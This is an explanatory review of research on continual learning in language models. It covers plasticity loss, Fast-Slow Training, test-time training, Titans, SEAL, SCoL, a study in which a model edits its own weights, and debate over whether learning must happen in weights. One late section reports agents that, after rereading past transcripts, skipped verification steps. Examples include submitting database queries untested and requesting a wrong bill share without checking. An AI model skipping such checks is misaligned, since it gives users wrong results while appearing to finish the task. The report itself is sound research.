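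Experience with other languages initially helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually, further training made every model slower to learn it. The two smallest began to decline immediately after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before decline begins. Doubling the size of a model multiplies T by about 1.8, so larger models can train for longer, but not in proportion to their size. For 7 billion weights, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, a model of roughly that size, on 15 trillion. If the formula holds that far beyond the models it was derived from, Llama-3-8B had begun to decline before its release. That would not necessarily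 make it hard to fine-tune, because the measured effects were small, and differences between languages often hid them.

Three of the models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switching between languages was not the only cause. The largest of the three took longer to fall below its starting performance with the mixture (475 billion tokens) than with switching (320 billion). None of the usual warning signs tracked the decline reliably. In the model with 106 million weights, average weight size fell for twelve cycles while learning got worse. In the model with 12 million weights, learning kept getting worse after the share of inactive units had stopped rising.

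Springer and colleagues found related problems in OLMo-1B, a general-purpose model trained by other developers. They fine-tuned versions of it saved at different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower than the earlier version on instruction-following and about 2% lower on several older skills. OLMo models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts that the decline would start later in these models, but also with larger models not having the problem at all.

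Only part of this is loss of plasticity. Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same size of change to the weights does more damage after longer pre-training. They confirmed this in small models by adding random noise to the weights. When the damage is to old skills, it is forgetting rather than loss of plasticity. For example, when they taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pre-training made it forget more but did not make it worse at the new task. The lower instruction-following score is better evidence of lost plasticity, because following instructions was the skill the model was learning.

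Developers may be able to reduce the problem during pre-training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, made language models easier to adapt. Some models that performed worse than others after pre-training outperformed them after further training. Weight decay also reduced overfitting and changed how the models used attention, so smaller weights may not fully explain the result.

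### Reinforcement learning that runs out of successes

A language model can also stop improving under reinforcement learning because its attempts no longer give it anything to learn from. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training on automatically checked answers can reduce the number of problems a model can solve at all, because it reinforces success on problems the model already solves and makes success on others less likely. If a model solves a new kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 1%. If all eight fail, they get the same score, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from that problem.

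From the outside, this looks the same as loss of plasticity, but a model in this state might still learn normally from examples of correct answers. Dohare and colleagues note that an agent's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to generate useful data.

### Fast-Slow Training

Tiwari and colleagues designed Fast-Slow Training so that some of what a model learns during reinforcement learning can go into its prompt (the fast part of the system) instead of its weights (the slow part). Every six steps of reinforcement learning, a program called GEPA revises the prompt. A separate model, GPT-5.2, reads the failed attempts and proposes small edits, and GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that work best on different problems. The model being trained then attempts each problem eight times, with the attempts divided among the prompts, and reinforcement learning updates the weights by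 comparing all eight scores.

The prompt is meant to hold lessons specific to a task, and the weights are meant to hold general ones. No rule assigns lessons to one or the other, since both are trained on the same reward. The prompts did collect narrow advice, such as a warning not to make up numbers when a program's calculation is long. But in mathematics, almost all of the improvement came from the weights.

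Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B. The table compares the score ceilings of Fast-Slow Training and of reinforcement learning alone, which the researchers estimated by fitting curves to the scores.

| Task | Ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Ceiling, Fast-Slow | Training steps to match reinforcement learning's best score | Total attempts to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting program output (CodeIO) | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0 times fewer | 51% fewer |
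| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer-hard) | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0 times fewer | 51% fewer |
| Mathematics (Polaris) | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times fewer | 16% fewer |

The last column includes the attempts GEPA uses to test prompts. The time saving is smaller because each CodeIO step took about twice as long. The researchers later shortened the steps by reusing some of GEPA's attempts.

At equal accuracy, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower than with reinforcement learning alone. It was no lower in mathematics, possibly because the starting model for that task was poor at following instructions. The weights that diverged less had also learned less of the task. On CodeIO, they scored 25.1% without the evolved prompt, compared with 38.1% for the weights from ordinary reinforcement learning. With the prompt, they scored 43.1%.

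To test plasticity, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on one task by each method and then trained all of them on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. After training on physics, the Fast-Slow model reached 24.2% and the other model 19.9%. After training on mathematics, the Fast-Slow model learned about as well as a model with no earlier task, while the other model fell to roughly zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that never succeeds gets no useful signal from reinforcement learning, so this collapse doesn't show that its weights had lost the capacity to change. Supervised training on correct answers would help to determine whether the weights had lost that capacity or the model only lacked a useful signal.

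The table at the start of this section uses results from a longer run, in which one model learned HoVer, CodeIO and physics in sequence. Reinforcement learning alone stalled on CodeIO. Neither replaying old examples nor penalising movement away from the original model helped, so forgetting and drift don't explain the stall by themselves. Optimising the prompt once at the start of each task raised the CodeIO score from 20.4% to 34.2%, and the full method raised it to 40.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from a good prompt for the new task, and need not mean the weights were more plastic.

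In a test with six easier tasks, a smaller model learned every task with both Fast-Slow Training and ordinary reinforcement learning. Fast-Slow Training did better on three tasks and about equally well on the others. This is a useful null result for ordinary reinforcement learning, but Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity may not appear over only a few tasks. If a company updated a model every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, and each update built on the last, the model would go through about 1,750 updates in a year.

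GPT-5.2 may also have given Fast-Slow Training an advantage by contributing knowledge that Qwen3-8B lacked. Tiwari and colleagues tried an alternative, LANPO, in which the model reflects on its own attempts without outside help. LANPO did worse than plain reinforcement learning on both CodeIO and HoVer-hard, but it also has no prompt optimiser, so this comparison doesn't settle how much GPT-5.2 contributed.

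The weights and prompts also become dependent on each other. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 21.2% with their own prompt but 17.9% with one that GEPA had optimised for the original model. To remove the need for a prompt, the researchers used self-distillation to train the prompt's lessons into the weights. The resulting model did better than the original model with a good prompt, but not as well as the full Fast-Slow system.

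## Systems that turn context into weight changes

Fast-Slow Training puts quick, task-specific lessons in a prompt and slower ones in the weights. Complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995, describes a similar division in the brain. In this theory, the hippocampus can store an episode after a single experience, while the neocortex changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays its episodes, and the neocortex learns from them.

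A simple estimate shows why one store would struggle to do both jobs. Suppose a system keeps a number w and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each new observation x:

w ← w + η(x − w)

With η = 0.5, a single observation moves the estimate halfway to the observed value, but ten later observations cut its influence to about a thousandth of what it was. With η = 0.01, the observation keeps 90% of its influence after ten more, but it moves the estimate only 1% of the way. A fast store can compensate for the small step by recording the observation and presenting it repeatedly. At η = 0.01, 69 repetitions move the estimate halfway. Mixing old examples into the repetitions also helps a network with many weights fit both the old and new examples, as replay did in the two-weight example.

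Several recent systems convert text that a model has read into changes to the model's weights. Some of these changes vanish at the end of a document and others are permanent, so saying that a system updates its weights doesn't specify how long the changes last. Classifying such a system requires knowing what changes, what triggers the change, when the system discards it, and what experiments have shown to last.

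### Test-time training

A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, so its cache grows with the text. A test-time training layer instead compresses the text into a fixed number of weights W, which it updates by gradient descent as the model reads:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

Here x_t is the current token, η is the step size, and ℓ is a loss that needs no human labels. A common choice is ℓ = ½‖W k_t − v_t‖², which trains W to produce the token's value v_t when given its key k_t. To recall a value, the layer applies W to a query. Ordinary training sets the weights that produce the keys, values and queries beforehand, and those weights stay fixed in use. Researchers call that training the outer loop and the updates to W the inner loop.

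Suppose keys have two components, values are single numbers, η = 1 and W starts at (0,0). If the text pairs the key (1,0) with 2 and then (0,1) with 3, W becomes (2,0) and then (2,3). The query (1,0) now returns 2. If the text later pairs (1,0) with 5, the error is 3, so W becomes (5,3) and the new value replaces the old one. Linear attention adds each new value to its memory, so it would return 7. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) identify this kind of accumulation as a reason linear attention does badly on very long texts.

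A test-time training layer can also forget. If the next key is (0.6,0.8) with a value of 0, W moves to (1.76,−1.32), and the answers to both earlier queries become wrong. Because the keys overlap, correcting the answer for one changes the answers for the others, just as training on a new task can damage performance on an old one.

The layer actually makes these weight changes, whereas the model never computes the equivalent change in Dherin's formula. However, the layer normally starts each new text from the same initial W, so it loses what it learned from the previous text, as if that text had only been in a context window.

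### Titans

Behrouz and colleagues built on this idea with a memory module that is itself a small neural network. It changes most when a token is surprising, which they measure by the gradient of the loss. With M for the module's weights, the update is

S_t = μ_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The first equation carries some of the previous step S_{t−1} into the current one. Without this carryover, the gradient could become very small after a few surprising tokens, and the module would miss important information that followed. If one token causes a step of size 1 and μ_t stays at 0.9, the next three steps have sizes of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 even if the later tokens cause no surprise. In the second equation, α_t determines how much of the old memory to erase. The model computes μ_t, η_t and α_t from each token, so it can drop the earlier surprise when the subject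 changes.

Besides its memory module, a Titans model has two other parts. Attention over a limited window acts as short-term memory, and a set of learned numbers called persistent memory holds knowledge about the task. The name is misleading here because persistent memory is fixed during use, while the memory module, which learns from the text, is normally reset. *Decision Titan* (2026) summarises three ways to combine the memory module with attention. The module can supply extra context for attention to read, run alongside attention and scale its output, or form a separate layer before attention.

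The benchmarks covered language modelling, common-sense reasoning, recall, time series, DNA and finding a fact hidden in a long text (needle-in-a-haystack tests). Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed transformers with the same context length, were competitive with transformers that could see the whole text, and worked on inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which reimplements the model, notes that the results are hard to reproduce because the original publication came without code and left several design choices unclear.

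Two million tokens would be about 20 days of an assistant's work at 100,000 tokens per working day. But a needle test presents them as one uninterrupted input, and none of these benchmarks tests whether a model remembers something from an earlier session. "Long-term" here means long compared with the attention window. M is a set of numbers, so a developer could save it at the end of a session and load it the next morning, but the tests don't show whether it would still be useful after months of varied work.

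### Nested Learning and Hope

Test-time training has one set of weights that changes with every token and another that doesn't change at all. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary transformers have the same two extremes. Attention responds immediately to each token, while the feed-forward weights stay fixed after training. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

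They instead treat a model as a set of nested learning problems, each of which learns from its own material and updates at its own rate. Pre-training is the slowest to update. On this view, it is a kind of in-context learning in which the context is the entire training set.

Behrouz and colleagues propose a continuum memory system, which replaces a transformer's feed-forward blocks with blocks that update at different rates. Suppose three blocks update every 16 tokens, every 1,000 tokens and every million tokens. In a session of 100,000 tokens, the first updates 6,250 times, the second updates 100 times, and the third doesn't update. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the slower blocks keep knowledge for longer. They argue that a model can partly recover knowledge that a fast block has overwritten, because the slower blocks may still hold it.

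The Hope model combines this memory with a version of Titans that also learns to change its own update rule. Some of its tests cover language modelling, reasoning and two long-text benchmarks, needle-in-a-haystack and BABILong. Others come closer to continual learning: picking up a new language, answering questions about a new body of text, and learning new categories without losing the old ones. The last of these measures retention while learning continues, but it is a fixed series of training stages, much shorter and more orderly than months of use by people who change their minds and return to old projects.

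Hope also leaves out the second phase of the biological memory process that motivates it. The first phase is a quick stabilisation soon after learning. In the second, which happens partly during sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experience and the cortex reorganises it. Behrouz and colleagues say they concentrate on the first phase, though they consider the second at least as important. In complementary learning systems theory, replay protects old knowledge, so different update rates alone may not be enough to protect it.

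### Compressing a context for reuse

Cartridges and In-place TTT both use trained parameters for some of what a context window would otherwise do, but they differ in how long those parameters last. In-place TTT resets its weight changes before each new input. It trains with a loss it can calculate from the input alone.

A cartridge is roughly a short, trained substitute for the keys and values a model would compute by reading a particular text. A developer trains it in advance, keeping the rest of the model fixed, through a form of distillation in which the teacher has access to the text. The keys and values for a 100,000-token document would take up about 39 gigabytes in the smaller of the two caches described earlier. A cartridge with 2,000 positions would take up about 0.8 gigabytes, and the developer could load it whenever someone asked about the document.

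Loading the cartridge gives the model access to the document, and unloading it returns the model to its original state. This makes it more like a file than a memory, although people can't read it. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, each stage of training attached a new cartridge to the same original model, so learning one text could not interfere with another, but it also could not make the model better at learning the next.

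Context distillation goes a step further by training the effect of a context into the model's own weights. It minimises the divergence between the original model with the context c and a new version without it, averaged over many inputs x:

D(π_θ(·|c,x) ‖ π_θ′(·|x))

Here θ are the original weights and θ′ are the new ones. In context distillation, c can be a fixed set of instructions that the developer no longer wants to include in every prompt. In self-distillation fine-tuning, a closely related method, c is a demonstration of how to answer x.

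The choice of training inputs determines how widely a lesson applies. Take the note that one repository needs `./dev check --serial`. For a request about that repository, the model might give the right command a probability of 0.95 with the note and 0.02 without it. The divergence is about 3.5, so training changes the model a lot. For a request about another repository, the model should favour `pytest` with or without the note, so the divergence is close to zero. Including such requests trains the new version to keep its existing behaviour on them. If the developer trains only on requests about the first repository, the loss does not penalise the new version for using the new command in other projects.

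Dherin's result suggests that distillation will usually be approximate, since the same θ′ has to work for every input, but Shenfeld's experiments show that it can still capture most of the information in a text. Information in the weights does not fade with time, but it can be lost through later updates. After such updates, O'Neill's model could no longer answer most questions about earlier facts. A useful test of long-term retention in weights therefore has to include many further updates.

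### SEAL

In distillation, a developer chooses the training method and the examples. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave some of these choices to the model. In their system, SEAL, the model responds to new information by writing a "self-edit", which may contain restatements and consequences of the information, or settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. A program then fine-tunes the model using the self-edit. Zweiger told MIT News that he hoped the model would learn to write the best kind of study sheet for itself.

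The model learns to write self-edits through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how well it performs after training on them. In the experiments on new facts, only the best of several self-edits for each passage earned a reward. This favors edits that teach the current passage well, but does not directly reward retaining what the model learned from earlier passages.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* describes self-edits as producing persistent weight updates. "Persistent" here means only that nobody removes the update. Whether the model can still use what it learned after a hundred more updates depends on how much those updates interfere with it.

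### Self-Consolidating Language Models

In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this and tried to reduce the interference. Their system, SCoL, lets the model choose where to store new information. For each passage, the model lists up to ten of its own layers. A program attaches LoRA adapters to those layers, trains the adapters on the passage and merges them into the weights. The updated model then chooses the layers for the next passage.

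To teach the model to choose well, Wang and colleagues scored each update by

r = u − λf

where u is accuracy on questions about the new passage, and f is the average fall in accuracy on earlier passages since the model learned them. Suppose one list of layers gives 45% on the new passage but costs 15 points on the old ones, while another gives 40% and costs 5 points. With λ = 1 the second list scores higher, at 0.35 against 0.30. With λ = 0 the first one wins.

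The researchers used the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each round of training, the model read 50 passages in turn and proposed ten lists for each. The program tried all ten and kept the update with the highest score. At the end of the round, the researchers went back to the model as it was at the start of the round and trained it to prefer the better lists. After two rounds, they tested the system on 100 new passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopaedia articles. In this test, the model had to use the first list it proposed for each passage.

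| Method | Accuracy just after learning each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure, one passage at a time | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL with no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, and the penalty for forgetting clearly helped. But after 100 updates, the SCoL model did worse on the earlier passages than the original model had without any updates, even though it had learned something from each one. Choosing which layers to update for each passage mainly helped the model learn the new passage. Always updating the last ten layers gave nearly the same retention.

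The comparison with SEAL is limited because Wang and colleagues gave every method the same training text, which a fixed SEAL model had written in advance. This isolated the effect of where updates go, but a SEAL model that wrote new training text after each update might have done better or worse.

SCoL tended to choose layers where the loss on the new passage was most sensitive to change. Its choices overlapped by 45% with the layers that had the highest Fisher information, compared with 36% for random choices. Elastic weight consolidation protects weights with high Fisher information, but it measures that information on old data, whereas Wang and colleagues measured it on the new passage. The two approaches need not conflict, because a layer can matter for the new passage without mattering much for old data.

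A second experiment used long documents without questions attached. SCoL read each document in segments of 2,048 tokens and was scored on how much more probable the new segment became and how much less probable the earlier ones became. It then answered a question without the document in its context. On 40 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, SCoL scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the full document in its context. On 20 documents twice as long, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%, a difference too small to mean much with so few documents. Ordinary fine-tuning on one segment after another scored 23.0%, while training a single adapter on the whole document at once scored 41.5%.

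This second test measures whether weights can replace a long context for a single question. The SQuAD test is better evidence about durable learning, because the model had to retain old passages while learning unrelated new ones. Wang and colleagues note that training SCoL takes a lot of compute, since it has to try every candidate update, and that with more rounds the model may settle on the same few layers for everything.

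### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL and SCoL still use gradient descent to make the changes. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, asked a model to write the new values itself. Their main result is that Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, increased its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. The procedure that led to this result was as follows:

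1. The model answers 256 practice problems. It receives the graded answers and a summary of how many ran out of tokens.
2. It writes Python code to inspect its weights and save new values. The software blocks gradients and optimisers.
3. It can run itself up to 20 times, either to read its internal vectors or to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems.
4. When it has an edit it wants to keep, the software tests that edit once on 256 reserved problems. The model then submits the edit or withdraws it.
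5. The researchers test submitted edits on the 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each.

In the best edit, the model just added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in each of Qwen3.5-27B's 48 linear-attention layers. These layers' memory of earlier text decays as they process more text. According to the model's explanation, the edit would make this memory decay faster, so that long reasoning would get stuck less often.

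The original model often got stuck. In one example, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%. This 7.5-point fall is close to the 6.6-point gain in accuracy, and almost all the answers the model finished in practice were already correct. The edit therefore seems to have helped the model finish problems it could already solve, with little sign of new mathematical knowledge. Fan and colleagues don't report whether a higher token limit would have had the same effect.

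The evaluation was careful. The researchers fixed the problems and the statistical test in advance, used the same random seeds for both versions, and reported all eight sessions. The model withdrew in five. The three edits it submitted raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and the last two gains were far too large to attribute to chance. But the study lacked a matched control, such as random edits of similar size that go through the same tests. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's diagnosis and how much from trying several changes and keeping one that worked.

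The claim that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions also needs qualification. Every session began with the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Each submitted edit replaced the last, and the software compared it with the original model instead of the edit it replaced. On the reserved problems, the 4.0-point edit had looked better than the 6.6-point edit that later replaced it. Accuracy would have fallen if the two had come in the opposite order.

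Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, the 4-billion model made changes that broke it and then withdrew them, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. But each smaller model had only one complete session of this kind. The 27-billion model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the others. It succeeded in a second session, where a lower limit allowed it to run more tests, but gained only 1.1 points. Fan and colleagues never tried the smaller models with the procedure that produced the 6.6-point gain. Larger models may well be better at this, but one model family and so few sessions can't establish how the ability depends on size.

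A repair experiment gives stronger evidence that the model can diagnose a fault. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise in a copy of the model, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and limited its extreme values. This raised accuracy on 200 problems to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The repair also changed 19 other matrices unnecessarily, and accuracy would have reached 55.0% if it had changed only the damaged one. However, the fault was easy to detect because the largest value in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, and this ratio was no higher than 162 in any other matrix. Weaker noise barely affected the model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find a subtle fault.

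No one seems to have independently replicated the self-rewriting result yet. The paper is dated 19 November 2026, so other groups have had little time to try. The closest earlier work is a blog post from the same month by Takehi and colleagues, in which a much stronger model edited a small one to stop it repeating itself. That result makes the general approach more plausible, but it doesn't test whether a model can improve itself.

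### How the systems compare

The table describes each system as its developers normally run it. A "text" can be a document, a conversation or any other single input.

| System | What changes | What triggers the change | When the change ends | What experiments have shown to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | A memory module's weights | Each token, especially a surprising one | At the start of a new text | Recall within one input of over 2 million tokens |
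| Hope | Blocks of weights with different update rates | Each block's update schedule | Fast blocks soon overwrite it; slower ones keep it longer | Learning over a series of training stages, with no test of long deployment |
| In-place TTT | Some of the model's existing weights | Each input | Before the next input | Nothing beyond the input |
| Cartridges | A small added component | A developer trains it on a body of text | When the developer unloads it | Information about that text, whenever the component is loaded |
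| Context distillation | The model's weights or an adapter | A developer starts a training run | Only if someone restores the old version | Three skills in sequence with a related method, but under a third of answers correct on earlier facts after twenty updates |
| SEAL | Weights, through training text and settings the model writes | New information or a new task | Only if someone restores the old version | 1.3% accuracy on earlier passages after 100 updates in Wang's test |
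| SCoL | Weights in layers the model selects | Each new passage | Only if someone restores the old version | 20.5% accuracy on earlier passages after 100 updates, below the original model's 28.2% |
| Self-rewriting | Values the model writes directly | A session that researchers start | When another edit replaces it | A gain on mathematics from a single edit, with no test of edits that build on one another |

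## Whether durable learning has to happen in the weights

Models lose much of what they learn through current methods of updating weights, and stores of notes are hard to keep accurate. How much these problems matter depends on how much an AI system has to learn after release to do useful work. Some forecasters think they are the main obstacle to AI systems that could take over whole jobs. Others expect long contexts, good notes and frequent new models to be enough.

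### The bottleneck argument

Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known version of the argument in a blog post in June 2025. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. According to the news site Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed when he appeared on Patel's podcast several months later. The argument has three premises:

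1. Doing a whole job well takes knowledge and skill that a worker can only build up on the job.
2. An AI system can't carry enough of this in its context window or its notes.
3. Current ways of updating weights can't reliably add it either.

If all three are true, models will keep getting better at separate tasks, but they won't replace an employee for months at a time until someone finds a better way for them to learn.

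In support of the first premise, Patel argued in 2025 that a job requires judgement and local knowledge many times a day. The tasks differ from person to person and from day to day, so developers can't train every skill in advance. To support the second, he asked listeners of the Dwarkesh Podcast to imagine learning the saxophone from earlier students' written notes. A student who has never played tries, fails, and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries.

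In June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel added a reason why more training before release might not help. Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results a program can check. The tasks must also be "grindable", his word for tasks that many copies of a model can attempt from the same starting point. Coding tasks are grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository. An order on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding.

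Developers can get round the problem by building copies of websites, but not of an election, a court case or a new business. The outcome of these may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision mattered. Even where reinforcement learning works, it provides "a relatively small amount of learning" for the computation it uses, as Sutskever put it in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*.

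Patel's later argument therefore requires a model that can learn from very few examples, as well as weights that can change after release. A model that needs thousands of attempts to learn something couldn't learn it from one election, wherever it stored the result.

### How well the premises hold up

Critics of the first premise mostly question how much depends on it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in his newsletter that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that models could transform the world even if they stayed near their current level and never learned continually. Mowshowitz's objection is compatible with the premise, because a system could do a large share of the work in an economy, one task at a time, without being able to hold any single job for six months.

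The second premise is partly about volume. Six months of an assistant's work might come to 12.5 million tokens, on the earlier estimate, and the largest context windows hold one or two million. But employees don't remember every word they read either. *Prosaic Continual Learning* asks whether anyone memorises 6,000 words of new information every day and keeps it for life. A worker with good documentation can look most things up, and a model reads far faster than a person.

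The question is also partly about the kind of knowledge involved, which is the point of the saxophone example. That example seems unfair in one respect, because the second student has never played, whereas a released model has already practised millions of tasks. An experienced player could use notes about a hall's acoustics or a conductor's habits. The comparison works better when a job needs a skill the model doesn't have yet.

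A laboratory could also train its next model on what happened when people used the last one, as Cursor does with Composer. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that if the time between releases fell from 50 days to an hour, this would amount to continual learning. Patel thinks laboratories are wasting the opportunity. He estimates that 30% to 50% of their computation goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the models.

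Training on data pooled from many users mainly teaches a model what those users have in common. Suppose 90 of 100 repositories run their tests with `pytest` and the other ten each use their own command. A model trained on all of them should try `pytest` in an unfamiliar repository, which is the best guess but wrong for the ten. To do better, it would have to learn each repository's command separately, and it takes less work to record the command in a file. Companies may also refuse to let an AI developer train on their private work.

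Notes therefore work well for facts about one workplace, and new model releases work well for skills that many workplaces share. Neither helps much with skills that are specific to one workplace and hard to put into words, such as knowing which of a client's complaints to take seriously. The bottleneck argument is strongest for such skills. It is an open question how much of an ordinary job consists of them, and the answer probably matters more to the argument than the size of context windows.

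The third premise is roughly right for long series of updates, as O'Neill's experiments with twenty facts showed. A few well-prepared updates can work much better, as in Shenfeld's experiments with three skills.

### Context and weights in the same environment

Mirtaheri and colleagues measured what context and weights each contribute when an agent works repeatedly in the same environment. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, 109 tasks from four environments. The agent fixed bugs in xarray, a Python library (22 tasks), managed files through simulated apps (21), took measurements in a simulated laboratory (22) and repaired queries to one financial database (44).

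The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only those attempts counted towards its score. It then learned from the graded results, practised the same task again, and moved on. Any improvement in the score therefore had to come from earlier tasks. The researchers ran every method on the same five orderings of the tasks.

To adapt through context, the agent reread transcripts of its own past attempts, up to 75,776 tokens. The researchers tried four policies for choosing the transcripts. The agent kept either the best attempt from every round, even if that attempt had failed, or at most one successful attempt per task. When space ran out, it either dropped the oldest transcripts or stopped adding new ones. To adapt through weights, the agent trained a LoRA adapter using GRPO or a self-distillation method called SDPO. The four context policies alone, the two training methods alone, and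 the eight pairings of a policy with a training method make fourteen ways to adapt.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors across the five orderings. The rows with transcripts use the policy that did best on average, which was to keep only transcripts of successes and stop adding them when there was no more room.

| What adapted | Library bugs | App tasks | Lab measurements | Database queries | Average |
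|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 ± 1.0 | 57.7 ± 0.8 | 15.6 ± 0.7 | 28.5 ± 0.7 | 28.8 ± 0.4 |
| Weights, by SDPO | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 44.8 ± 1.2 | 19.2 ± 0.6 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 27.1 ± 0.3 |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8 ± 1.3 | 61.3 ± 1.3 | 31.8 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 1.1 | 37.0 ± 0.7 |
| Context | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 78.2 ± 3.4 | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 49.4 ± 1.0 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 ± 1.4 | 76.8 ± 1.5 | 50.2 ± 4.3 | 30.6 ± 0.8 | 48.2 ± 1.6 |
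| Context and GRPO | 37.6 ± 1.4 | 74.5 ± 4.1 | 58.1 ± 1.2 | 36.3 ± 1.6 | 51.6 ± 1.3 |

Rereading transcripts added 20.6 points to the average. GRPO added 8.2 points by itself but only 2.2 on top of the transcripts, so much of what the agent learned from GRPO was probably also available from the transcripts. The 2.2-point gain is uncertain because it varied across the five orderings (−0.6, 2.5, 0.4, 6.7 and 2.3 points), and one ordering accounted for more than half of the total.

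The case for combining the two is stronger across all four context policies, because GRPO raised the average with each of them. It helped most with the weakest policy, which kept failed attempts as well as successful ones and stopped adding attempts when the context was full. With that policy, GRPO raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved the result in all 20 combinations of environment and ordering. But an agent that kept only successful attempts reached 49.4% without training, so choosing better examples helped about as much as reinforcement learning.

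These results are limited evidence of how either route would perform over a long job. GRPO took only eight training steps per task. On the database, which had twice as many tasks as the other environments, GRPO alone did about as well as the best context policy, so weight updates might catch up over a longer series. On the library bugs, an agent that kept the best attempt from every round filled its context around the fourth task and worked from about three earlier tasks for the rest of the series. A few relevant examples evidently help a lot, but an agent whose context is full in this way has stopped learning through it.

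The setting also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because GRPO had 32 graded attempts at every task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Patel's argument is about jobs that offer one attempt and no grade, so this experiment can't show how well either route would work there.

### Experience that teaches an agent to skip checks

With transcripts in its context, the agent explored less. It almost stopped looking up app documentation, and even its successful attempts became shorter. It also began to skip steps that the new task still needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running anything first.

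In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request each roommate's share, which was $29.75. In one attempt, the agent with transcripts alone requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. An agent also trained with GRPO calculated the correct share and read the requests back before submitting. The agent with transcripts alone succeeded in 10 of its 16 attempts, and the agent with both succeeded in all 16.

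Adding GRPO generally brought back this kind of checking while lookups of familiar information stayed low. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a transcript encourages the agent to copy a procedure, and that reinforcement learning corrects the copying where it lowers reward. SDPO did not consistently have this effect. Its teacher is shown a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. The researchers hypothesize that the teacher may therefore explore little, and that a student imitating it could learn to skip exploration without having the same information.

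The extra checks may not have caused the extra successes. On the last database task in one ordering of the tasks, the unadapted agent and the agent trained with GRPO ran a query in every attempt, while the agent with transcripts never did. All three failed every attempt because the grader required the rows in an order that the task didn't specify.

In a smaller test, Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had adapted through both weight updates and saved transcripts and retested them on tasks they had already met. They removed the transcripts to see what remained in the weights. On the library bugs, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both its adapter and its transcripts, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the transcripts. On the app tasks, the agent did worse with only its adapter than the original model did. So weight updates stored something useful in some environments,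 although the test covered only one ordering and the agent may have been remembering particular tasks.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

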